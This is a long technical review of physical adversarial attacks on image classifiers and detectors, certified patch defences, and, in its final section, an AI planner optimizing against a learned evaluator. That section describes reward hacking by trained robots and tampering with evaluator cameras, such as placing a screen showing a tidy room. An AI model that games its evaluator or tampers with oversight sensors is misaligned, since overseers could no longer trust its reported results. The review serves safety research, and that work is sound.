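The reports also don't give the number of passes, the range of speeds, distances or light levels, or the success rate. They mention no comparison with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so readers can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the windows. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, even a plain grey patch made people harder to detect. A measurement would also need repeated passes of an ordinary car, since these systems make errors without any attack. Jalopnik cites a report from the town of Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

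The test is therefore decent evidence that a pattern can beat 11 open detectors and still fail on a commercial product, but only weak evidence that the final version works.

### Attackers who can test on the target

These results may mean that laboratory studies overstate the danger. Patches failed on most of REAP's images, 28 of 30 combinations failed on commercial cars, and five pairings of attack and detector never made a simulated car run a stop sign. A pattern printed from a published paper and stuck on a road sign will probably have no effect.

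But most of these attacks weren't adapted to the systems they were tested on. Wang and colleagues designed their patterns on two research models and didn't revise them after seeing how the cars responded. The attacks in the 2023 paper went from never working to working often once they were adapted to the whole driving system. The Flock test also failed at first, then appeared to succeed after the team saw the result and covered more of the car.

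Adapting an attack to a real car is slow. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes a run, mostly because somebody had to circle back and change the signs. At that pace, Swearingen's 31 million software tests would take about 170 years. Wang and colleagues also note that the light changes over a long session, making later runs hard to compare with earlier ones.

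An attack with few numbers to adjust needs far fewer trials. The shadows that Zhong and colleagues cast on road signs took about 90 to 130 queries to find, which would take four to six hours of driving. However, their search used the classifier's probabilities, while a car's display shows only whether the car has recognized the sign, so a search using the display would probably take longer.

An attacker can also choose among ready-made patterns instead of searching for one. On the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked, both every time. Someone who owned that model could have found them in an afternoon and then used them against other cars of the same model, presumably with similar success. The 6.7% figure applies to an attacker who must pick both the pattern and the target blindly. An attacker who can test first needs only one pattern that works on the target, but none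 of the patterns worked for the other four pairs of car and sign.

In two early demonstrations, researchers had the advantage of having Teslas to experiment on. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on the road surface and made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at McAfee lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with black tape, and older Teslas read the sign as 85 and began to speed up. Both demonstrations show that production cars could make dangerous errors, but neither gives a success rate for today's cars.

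A commercial model may not stay secret. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, reported in September that hackers had extracted the software from Flock's cameras. If that software includes the detection model, an attacker could test attacks on it millions of times, instead of relying on attacks to transfer from a different model.

Attackers without such access can design a pattern on several models at once, but adding models doesn't always improve transfer. When Liu and colleagues ran an older multi-model method on a more varied set of models, its patterns transferred worse than those from a newer method that used a single model, because the models' gradients conflicted. They consider transfer the main remaining obstacle to physical attacks, now that simulators handle light and viewpoint fairly well. Their tests didn't include the kind of memory that protected real signs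 in the commercial tests.

Success rates on research models are therefore a poor predictor of how a pattern will affect an unfamiliar product, and are usually too high. None of the 30 combinations involved a pattern optimized on a commercial car's own responses, so the low rates on commercial cars don't show how well these cars would resist an attacker who can experiment on the same model of car for weeks.

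## What a classifier must withstand, and which defences provide it

A classifier that resists every published attack may still be unsafe, because an attacker can keep trying patterns until one works. A useful requirement therefore has to cover everything the attacker could do.

For an input-space attacker, researchers usually require that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, x the original image and y its correct label. One wrong answer anywhere in the ball counts as a failure.

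For a physical attacker, let A be the feasible set and r(a, t) the picture that the camera takes after change a under viewing condition t. The requirement becomes

P[f(r(a, t)) = y] ≥ 1 − η for every a in A,

where the probability runs over the viewing conditions. If η is 0.1, no sticker, texture or shadow in A may cause errors in more than 10% of views. The attacker picks a, so the classifier has to cope with the worst one, but the attacker has to take t as it comes. Anything about the view that the attacker does control belongs in a. Someone who positions a board so that its shadow falls on a sign at 8:30 a.m. has chosen the time of day as well as the shadow.

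A classifier can meet the physical requirement but fail the input-space one. In the earlier example with two pixels and three views, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could fool the classifier from any single view, but no budget was enough to fool it from both front and rear. The classifier is therefore always right from at least one of the three views, so it meets the physical requirement with η = 2/3 even against an unlimited budget.

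A defence can also withstand small changes but fail against the large ones a physical attacker may make. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes, but by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got all of them wrong. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also worked, typically within six tries and without any knowledge of the model. These tests were digital, but an attacker could draw a similar line with a pen.

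### Which changes belong in the feasible set

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what their input must preserve. The most restricted attacker must produce an input indistinguishable from a given original. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match only has to keep it watchable. Other attackers can start from any input, provided that it looks innocent or carries some payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no such constraint. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes and didn't find one.

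They also ask whether an attacker would bother attacking the classifier. Somebody who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind knocks signs down too, so the designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

If a bag hides the sign, the image no longer shows what the sign is, so no classifier can be expected to identify it. Such changes must therefore be excluded from A, and another part of the car, such as a map of known signs, has to handle them.

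A sticker still has some advantages for an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and go undetected for longer. A misread sign may also be more dangerous than a missing one.

A driver who wants to defeat a number-plate camera could use a clear spray, a retractable cover or fake mud, all of which also work if a person checks the photograph. At a checkpoint with a human guard, a good prosthetic disguise works better than patterned glasses because it also fools the guard.

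The laziest attack is to change nothing and wait for an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and any defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes it easier. Suppose a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, it is worth having only when the share of inputs under attack exceeds

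c / (c + g).

For one defence that trains on small perturbations, the break-even share was 7.1%.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of this argument. His co-authors hold that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of its input space. Goodfellow replies that volume is mostly irrelevant, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks out a set of images that has zero volume but very probably contains an error. The physical evidence supports Goodfellow, since printing and changes in viewpoint remove most fooling inputs, but a gradient search can still find one that remains.

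### Adding randomness

Physical attacks have to survive changes of view, so a defender might try adding more of these changes in software. One defence from 2018 randomly resized each picture and padded it with a random border before classifying it. Under its designers' strongest attack, Inception v3 with this defence correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally labelled correctly. That attack covered a small, fixed set of resizings and borders, and the designers thought covering many more would be computationally impossible.

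Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke the randomised defence using expectation over transformation (EOT), drawing new random transformations at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.0% with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence had only added another random component to t, and attackers already knew how to average over t.

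Other defences used steps that have no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or rebuilding the picture from pieces of clean photographs. Athalye and colleagues ran these steps normally but computed the gradient as though the steps had left the picture unchanged, much as Xu and colleagues later did with a real printer. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy in its designers' tests, but under this attack its accuracy also fell to 0%.

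"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, random or useless for finding adversarial examples. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Training on adversarial examples held up better. One network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

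The paper also lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a single-step attack that beats a many-step one. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases and that passing it doesn't prove a defence sound. Without a proof of robustness, a defence's measured accuracy shows only how well it withstands the strongest attack tried so far.

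### Training on small changes and on rectangles

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

At each step of adversarial training, an attack finds a change δ that raises the loss L as much as possible within the budget, and the weights are then adjusted to lower the loss on the altered picture. This directly targets the input-space requirement.

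Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether adversarial training also helps against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers. They simulated both attacks on digital images, with full access to the defended networks. Against strong attacks, the best adversarially trained face recognizer scored under 40%, and the best sign classifier under 50%. Randomized smoothing, a second standard method, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. It scored slightly above 60% on the signs but under 20% on the faces.

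The training had worked against the attack it was meant for. One of the face recognizers kept 74% accuracy when an attacker changed every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, while an ordinary network scored 0%. The glasses make a different kind of change, altering only a small area of the image but by almost any amount.

Wu and colleagues therefore kept the training method but changed the attack it used. Their attack slides a grey rectangle over the picture, finds the position that raises the loss most, and optimizes the pixels within the rectangle. Training on the resulting images raised accuracy against strong sticker attacks to over 90%. The network still recognized every clean stop sign, and its accuracy across all sign types was about 95%, compared with nearly 99% for the ordinary network. The face recognizer also became much more robust to the glasses, although nobody had trained it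 on them.

The stop-sign test used only 40 pictures, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. Simulation probably favoured the attacker, who didn't have to cope with printing or changes of viewpoint. But on signs, training with squares of 7 by 7 pixels worked significantly better than training with rectangles of 10 by 5, though their areas are almost the same. An attacker who knows which shapes the defender used could look for one that the training handles badly.

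### Proving that one patch can't work

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given kind can change the classifier's answer on a particular picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes the best-known certified defence against patches. The defence works with any image classifier and assumes that the attacker controls one square of limited size, anywhere in the picture.

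The defender first prepares a set of masks, which are blank squares placed on a grid, so that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Take a row of six pixels, a patch two pixels wide and a spacing of two. The masks must then be three pixels wide, and masks over pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 cover every possible position of the patch.

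PatchCleanser then classifies the picture as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask pictures get the same minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

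Suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and only the second of three masks covers the sticker. In the first round, the classifier predicts "speed limit", "stop" and "speed limit". When further masks are added to the second one, the prediction remains "stop". The defence therefore returns "stop", although two of the three first-round predictions were "speed limit".

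The proof requires only that the classifier give the right label to a clean picture under every pair of masks, which the defender checks. If an attacker then adds any patch of the permitted size, at least one mask covers it and gives the right label, so the first round can't agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is in the minority. All its two-mask pictures get the right label, so the defence returns that label before it reaches step 3.

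Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. It is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker within the assumptions, including one who knows the defence and has the model's weights. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the picture.

### Current figures

The condition is hard to meet when a small detail decides the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with 36 masks, which gives 666 combinations to check per picture. In one of their networks, the error rate was about 3% with a mask near the border but 50% to 59% with a mask over the centre, which hid the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. None of that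 network's 651 speed-limit pictures passed.

They then trained the classifiers on signs with random pairs of these masks applied, more often near the centre. The defence itself stayed the same, so the proof still holds. The table compares the results with other recent figures.

| Defence | Pictures | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
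| PatchCURE, a faster successor, run in 2026 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask, 2025 | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks, 2026 | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The highest ImageNet figure, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), calls for some caution. *CertMask* uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. The theorems in the paper's main text prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but they don't rule out an attacker who splits the remaining votes among different labels.

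Suppose k is 2 and the classifier predicts "stop" under the two of six masks that cover a sticker. If it predicts "stop", "yield", "yield" and "speed limit" under the other four, then "stop" has three votes and "yield" has exactly two, so the rule returns "yield". An attacker may rarely be able to arrange this, but a certificate has to cover the case, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

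Saxena and colleagues also tested the defence against actual digital patches on the traffic signs. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.2% on clean signs and 76.6% on patched ones, while the defended version scored 93.7% and 85.7%. The defence loses 5.5 points on clean signs and gains 9.1 on patched ones, so by the break-even rule it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of signs carry a patch. These patches were fairly weak, however, because the attack put them at random positions. If a better attack always fooled the ordinary network, and the defended one kept only its guaranteed 60% accuracy, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

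### What a certificate covers on the road

A patch certificate fits the physical requirement better than a norm ball. It holds for any colours inside the patch, so it doesn't matter how the sticker prints or how the light falls on it. If the clean sign passes the certification check in 90% of viewing conditions, no single sticker within the size limit can cause errors in more than the other 10%. This assumes the sticker affects only the pixels it covers. Lens blur spreads it slightly further, so the defender should allow for a slightly larger patch.

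The 60% for traffic signs is an average over pictures of many signs, so it doesn't mean that each sign is safe in 60% of views. A speed-limit sign might fail the check from every angle while a sign with a distinctive shape passes from every angle.

Many of the attacks that worked in physical tests also exceed the size limit. The eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of the picture, and the toaster patch worked well at about 10%. Eykholt and colleagues put two stickers on their stop sign, but the certificates above allow for only one. Xiang and colleagues can extend their method to several patches, but it then has to hide more of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCURE couldn't certify any 224-by-224 picture against two 48-by-48-pixel patches, each under 5% of the area.

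The check also starts from a clean picture, as in the test set, but on the road a car's camera may photograph a sign that already has a sticker on it. If the sticker has caused the classifier to mislabel the sign, masking the sticker changes the label, so the masked pictures disagree with the unmasked one and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that this always happens with the earlier masking defences. These may still return the right label, but they can't confirm that it is safe to rely on.

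MRCert closes part of this gap by checking combinations of up to four masks. Among ImageNet pictures misclassified because of a real 2% patch attack, it returned the right label with a valid certificate for 24.8%, compared with 0% for PatchCURE. The trade-off is lower certified accuracy on clean pictures, at 39.5% compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

Defenders can certify far more pictures if they only guarantee to raise an alarm when there is an attack, not to recover the right label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), the share of pictures with guaranteed detection was 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below clean accuracy on three datasets, one of them traffic signs. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose. A car that slows down at each alarm might cope with this, though a fully driverless car may not, because nobody can take over.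 *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses another weaker guarantee, that the right label stays among the model's top few. Its method certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples against patches 96 pixels wide.

### Using more than one view

None of these patch defences helps if the classifier already fails on a clean object seen from an unusual angle. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) and the companion paper by Ruan and colleagues apply adversarial training to the camera position instead of the pixels. This reduces the errors that occur without an attack, but it gives no guarantee for new objects, as AlexNet's failures after pose training showed.

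A robot can also move its camera and look again. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a system that uses what it has seen so far to improve its understanding of the scene over a few steps. The system was trained on generic patches so that it wouldn't learn to resist only one attack, and the paper reports a 95% reduction in attack success across a range of unseen attacks. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) develops the idea further. Moving the camera gives the defender some control over t, which helps most against patterns that work only from a narrow range of views. An attacker who knows how the robot moves could optimize a pattern for the views it will seek out.

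A simpler way to combine views is the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed for cars. Suppose an attack wins each frame with probability p, the frames are independent, and the car votes over five of them. The attack needs at least three, so it wins the vote with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

The "abstract art" stickers won 84.8% of frames. In a majority vote over five independent frames, they would win all five about 44% of the time, exactly four 39% and exactly three 14%, for a total of 97% of votes. For an attack that wins 40% of frames, those chances are about 1%, 8% and 23%, or 32% of votes, and over 25 independent frames it would win only about 15% of votes. Voting therefore hurts attacks that win less than half the frames and helps those that win more.

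The vote also determines how large an η the car can tolerate. If no attack can succeed on more than 10% of frames, voting over five independent frames reduces any attack's success rate to below 1%.

Real consecutive frames are not independent, because they show the sign from nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light. If all five frames always gave the same result, voting would change nothing. The middle column below assumes that the five frames all give the same result half the time and are independent otherwise.

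| Attack wins each frame | Vote, independent frames | Vote, half the time identical | Vote, always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8% | 97.2% | 91.0% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 35.9% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

Correlation between frames weakens both effects, but it hurts the defender most in the last row, where the attack succeeds about six times as often as it does with independent frames. Spacing the frames further apart along the approach would reduce the correlation but leave the car less time to brake after the vote.

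## What the evidence implies for an AI that plans against a learned evaluator

In the attacks described so far, someone wanted a model to make a mistake. Now suppose a household robot has to tidy a room, and a learned evaluator scores the result from camera pictures. The robot compares possible plans and picks the one with the highest expected score. Nobody is looking for an error, but if the evaluator would give some untidy version of the room 0.95 and the tidy version 0.90, the robot picks the untidy one.

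One might hope that such an evaluator needs less robustness than research on adversarial examples suggests:

1. The planner searches for outcomes that the evaluator scores highly.
2. It can change the evaluator's input only by acting in the world.
3. The world admits few of the inputs that fool such models.
4. So the evaluator needs less robustness than one that faces an input-space attacker.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. An evaluator that scores every possible picture correctly also scores correctly every picture a robot could bring about, so considering only those pictures can't make the requirement stricter. It is less clear whether doing so makes the requirement much easier to meet. The physical attacks are only an analogy, because people made them, mostly against classifiers and detectors. But several groups have recently optimized robots and planners directly against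 learned models.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot did what it was told. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

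The group then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per reward. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer's scores, 10.0% after training on the simulator's record, and 8.3% before either kind of training.

The robot could affect its score only by moving things in front of a camera, but this gave little protection because a robot can easily open a drawer. Robometer also erred without a crafted pattern. Given a random success and a random failure from before training, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, close to chance.

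Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a high score r but penalizes departures from the robot's initial behaviour. For each kind of outcome c,

new share of c = old share of c × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average for all runs. It doesn't have to outscore success. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. As a rough illustration, give every run the average score of its kind and set β to 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%.

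The same reasoning identifies cases where an evaluator's errors do no harm. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. In one arrangement, Robometer scored stacks of the decoy higher on average than correct stacks, and training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. The group had predicted all three results before training. An attacker trying to expose Robometer's errors would have stacked the decoy every time, but the robot, trained for a high score, learned to do so only where decoy stacks scored higher on average.

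An evaluator can also be too unreliable for the robot to learn the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained to assemble a nut using only scores from a vision-language model. Its scores rose, but it never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports similar scoring errors on real robots by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed to judge a robot's progress. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

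Training selected these robots' behaviour by the evaluator's score, and none of them planned against the evaluator. Applying the results to a planner is therefore an extrapolation, but a small one, because a planner also selects its plans by the evaluator's score.

### Imagined outcomes

Many planners score a plan before carrying it out. They use a world model, a network that predicts the results of a series of actions, and the evaluator scores the prediction. The evaluator's input then comes from a network instead of the physical world, so the physical limits on adversarial inputs no longer apply.

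Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a longer search affects a planner's success. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door into another room. The planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal, and sampled 300 more similar to those. It repeated this for up to 60 rounds. When carried out, the plans from round 11 solved 56% of the problems, compared with 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. In one failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

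On this task, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, this failure rate ranged from 14% to 68% in seven and was at most 8% in the other six.

The planner could choose only 25 actions per plan and had no direct control over the predicted pictures, but this was enough to exploit the model's errors. The training data for the door task contained an error: the agent moved twice as far in the pictures as in the recorded positions. The search found oversized actions that exploited this discrepancy. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the 52% to 37%. The same limit made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because there the planner had combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

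Some planners also adjust the predicted states directly, which gives the search more freedom. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes one that ignores the gradient with respect to those states so that the optimizer can't exploit that gradient.

Tian and colleagues added a second network that estimates, from the predicted states, which actions would have led from one to the next. They penalized plans whose actions disagreed with this estimate, which raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. Since the penalty was part of the score, the planner's search could also favor plans that evaded it. This may be why success fell back to 65% with 60 rounds of search.

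A plan that fools the world model is easier to catch than one that fools the evaluator, because the evaluator can score the actual result once the robot carries out the plan. When the agent in the door task stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan again from wherever it ended up, its success rate rose from 54% after the first plan to 88% after the second. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) goes further by running the plans in a simulator and retraining the world model on what happened. Both remedies assume that the robot can recover from its first mistake.

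### A small set and a long search

Even if a planner can act only through the physical world, and few real scenes fool the evaluator, the planner may still find one by trying many plans. Suppose that one bad plan in 1,000 gets a perfect score. A planner that tries 100 bad plans at random has about a 10% chance of finding one of these, and a planner that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. If physical limits make such plans a thousand times rarer, the chance with 10,000 tries drops to about 1%, but with ten million tries success is nearly certain again. A planner that uses its failures to guide the search needs fewer tries.

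The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory to show how a search can find a rare exception. Fermat's primality test checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every whole number a below n, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. Below 1,000 there are 168 primes and only one Carmichael number, 561, so a number in that range that passes for every a is almost certainly prime. But anyone who searches the range for a multiple of 3, other than 3 itself, that passes for every a will get 561. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera that shows smiling people, and 561 corresponds to a camera that somebody has tampered with.

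A planner's situation differs from an ordinary attacker's in several ways, some of which help it:

| | Person attacking a classifier | AI planning against an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wrong answer | A high score, deserved or not |
| Appearance | Usually has to look innocent | Matters only if somebody is watching |
| Time | Often a few seconds in view | Possibly months |
| Reach | A sticker, a garment or a lamp | Anything its actions can affect, including the sensors |
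| Gradients | Often available from the model's weights | Available only through a simulator or world model |
| Trials | Cheap in software, slow on the real target | Cheap in simulation, slow in the world |

An attack could work much better if it doesn't have to look innocent. When Sharif and colleagues allowed only modest changes to the colours of their eyeglass frames, impersonation almost always failed, even on digital images. An AI alone in a building could cover a whole wall with a pattern and keep adjusting it. Nobody has tested this, so it is an inference from attacks by people.

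### A screen in front of the camera

The planner could also put a screen in front of the evaluator's camera. If the evaluator takes a 224-by-224 input, a 1920-by-1080 screen that fills its view has about 41 pixels for each input pixel. Apart from blur and errors in colour and brightness, the planner could then set almost every input value separately. Xu and colleagues overcame similar errors by including a real printer and phone in the optimization. A screen would also be much faster than a printer. At 60 pictures a second, it could show 5.2 million patterns a day, so the 31 million tests behind the patterned Toyota would take about six days if the evaluator scored every picture and the planner saw the scores.

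People already use screens to deceive cameras. Some cameras add a cryptographic signature to each photograph to prove its origin. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues describe a very effective attack on such schemes, in which someone uses one of these cameras to photograph fake content on a television or projected onto a surface. The resulting photograph has a valid signature even though the scene it shows is fake.

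A planner with a screen may not need an adversarial pattern at all, because it could simply show a picture of a tidy room. If a₁ is tidying up, a₂ is putting up the screen, and both produce the same pixels, then

r(a₁, t) = r(a₂, t),

and every evaluator that sees only those pixels has to give both the same score. Robustness training can't help, because the evaluator is already right about what the picture shows. A bag over a stop sign raised the same problem, and there the designers of a car could leave the sign to a map. A planner will put up the screen if that scores best, so somebody has to prevent or detect it by other means.

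Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose this problem in general form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a planner that looks for actions after which the cameras will show a good future. Some actions would make the cameras show happy people whatever was really happening. The planner's predictive model may contain the fact that somebody tampered with the camera, even though the picture doesn't show it, and they ask how to train the model to report such facts.

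Tampering takes more effort when there are more cameras to fool. Suppose the planner maximizes its score minus its effort, and a room that looks tidy scores 1. Tidying takes 0.4 units of effort, and putting up a screen takes 0.15, with one screen needed per camera. With one camera, the screen nets 0.85 and tidying nets 0.6, so the planner puts up the screen. With three cameras, the screens net 0.55, so it tidies. But if the room is messier and tidying takes 0.5, tidying nets 0.5 and the planner goes back to screens. The evaluator is the same in both three-camera cases, so its safety depends on the task.

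A good enough fake also fools all the cameras at once. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the camera views still agree with one another. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* (2023) similarly defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements together to create the illusion of a good result.

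ARC considers whether people could protect sensors well enough that tampering is always harder than doing the task. It sees some reason for hope, because people can install many redundant sensors, use other AI systems to look for weaknesses, and treat any suspicious record as possible tampering. But ARC worries that if people keep improving the sensors, the system might behave well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically. It also finds it frightening to rely on AI systems that would tamper if they could and are restrained only by the balance of physical power. The readings also end up as data in a computer, and a planner that gained control of that computer could change the data directly, which would make it an input-space attacker.

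ARC mainly hoped to detect whether a result looks good for the normal reason or a different one. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, a staff member, speaking personally, writes that ARC has mostly set this work aside for now and that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

### Slow trials and many views

A planner in the real world can't compute how the score would change if it moved a chair slightly. It has to move the chair and check the score, and such trials are slow. Slow trials probably rule out patterns with thousands of separately chosen colours, but they matter less for attacks with few parameters, such as the shadows on road signs.

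Each drawer-training run took 5,040 attempts. At a minute each, that would take 84 hours on a real robot, which is slow but feasible. The experiment required no training on a real robot, because the robots learned in simulation and the error carried over to the real arm. People who design camouflage for cars use simulators for the same reason.

Evaluators that combine many views should be harder to fool with a pattern that works only from certain angles. This too is an analogy, drawn from the tests on road signs and moving cars. Combining views does not help with errors that are the same from every view. For example, Robometer received eight frames of a robot opening the wrong drawer, and all eight showed it opening that drawer competently.

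The most important thing in the evaluator's favour may be that the planner selects for high scores, not for errors. An evaluator can misjudge many scenes without harm, as long as good outcomes score higher than the bad ones the planner could reach instead. Luo and colleagues turned this condition into a test that people can run before training. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, and people label the results and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. The test was correct in all nine cases they tried.

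They also repaired the reward without any labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, re-rendered the pictures and scored them with Robometer. With the wrong drawer moved back, the wrong-drawer failures from before training averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all runs, so training no longer favoured them. On the real arm, the share of wrong-drawer failures was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% with the original scores. The repair works only for training in a simulator, where moving the objects back takes no effort.

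### How much error is tolerable

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave et al., 2023) considers alignment methods in which a helper model trains or checks a more powerful main model. It rates the danger by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The incentive is rated "high" for training on a learned reward model, because that training selects for higher scores. Imitating human demonstrations is rated "low" on incentive, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance.

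"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" cautions that greater capability may not make a system robust to attack. It describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The attacking program won 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It could influence KataGo's input only by placing stones according to the rules, so this is another case in which an attacker succeeded with limited control over its target's input. It won only about 3% of games against two other Go programs that it hadn't trained against, which suggests that keeping a planner from practising on its evaluator would help protect the evaluator.

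Gleave and colleagues estimate a 20% chance that someone will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that someone will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever will. By "solved" they mean only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They are more hopeful about alignment methods that still work when the helper system is vulnerable.

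Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in what an AI learns to value would be disastrous. People's values differ too, and an AI whose values were off by a similar amount might do no worse than another person in charge. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, and an AI might likewise learn values without missing an essential one, even though leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace concludes that how close the AI's values need to be is a quantitative question that nobody knows the answer to.

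The comparison with faces works for an AI that produces typical examples of what it has learned, but less well for one that searches for the highest score. Tian and colleagues optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave it a 99% probability of being a tabby cat. The mosaic didn't look like a cat, even though the classifier had presumably learned quite well what cats look like.

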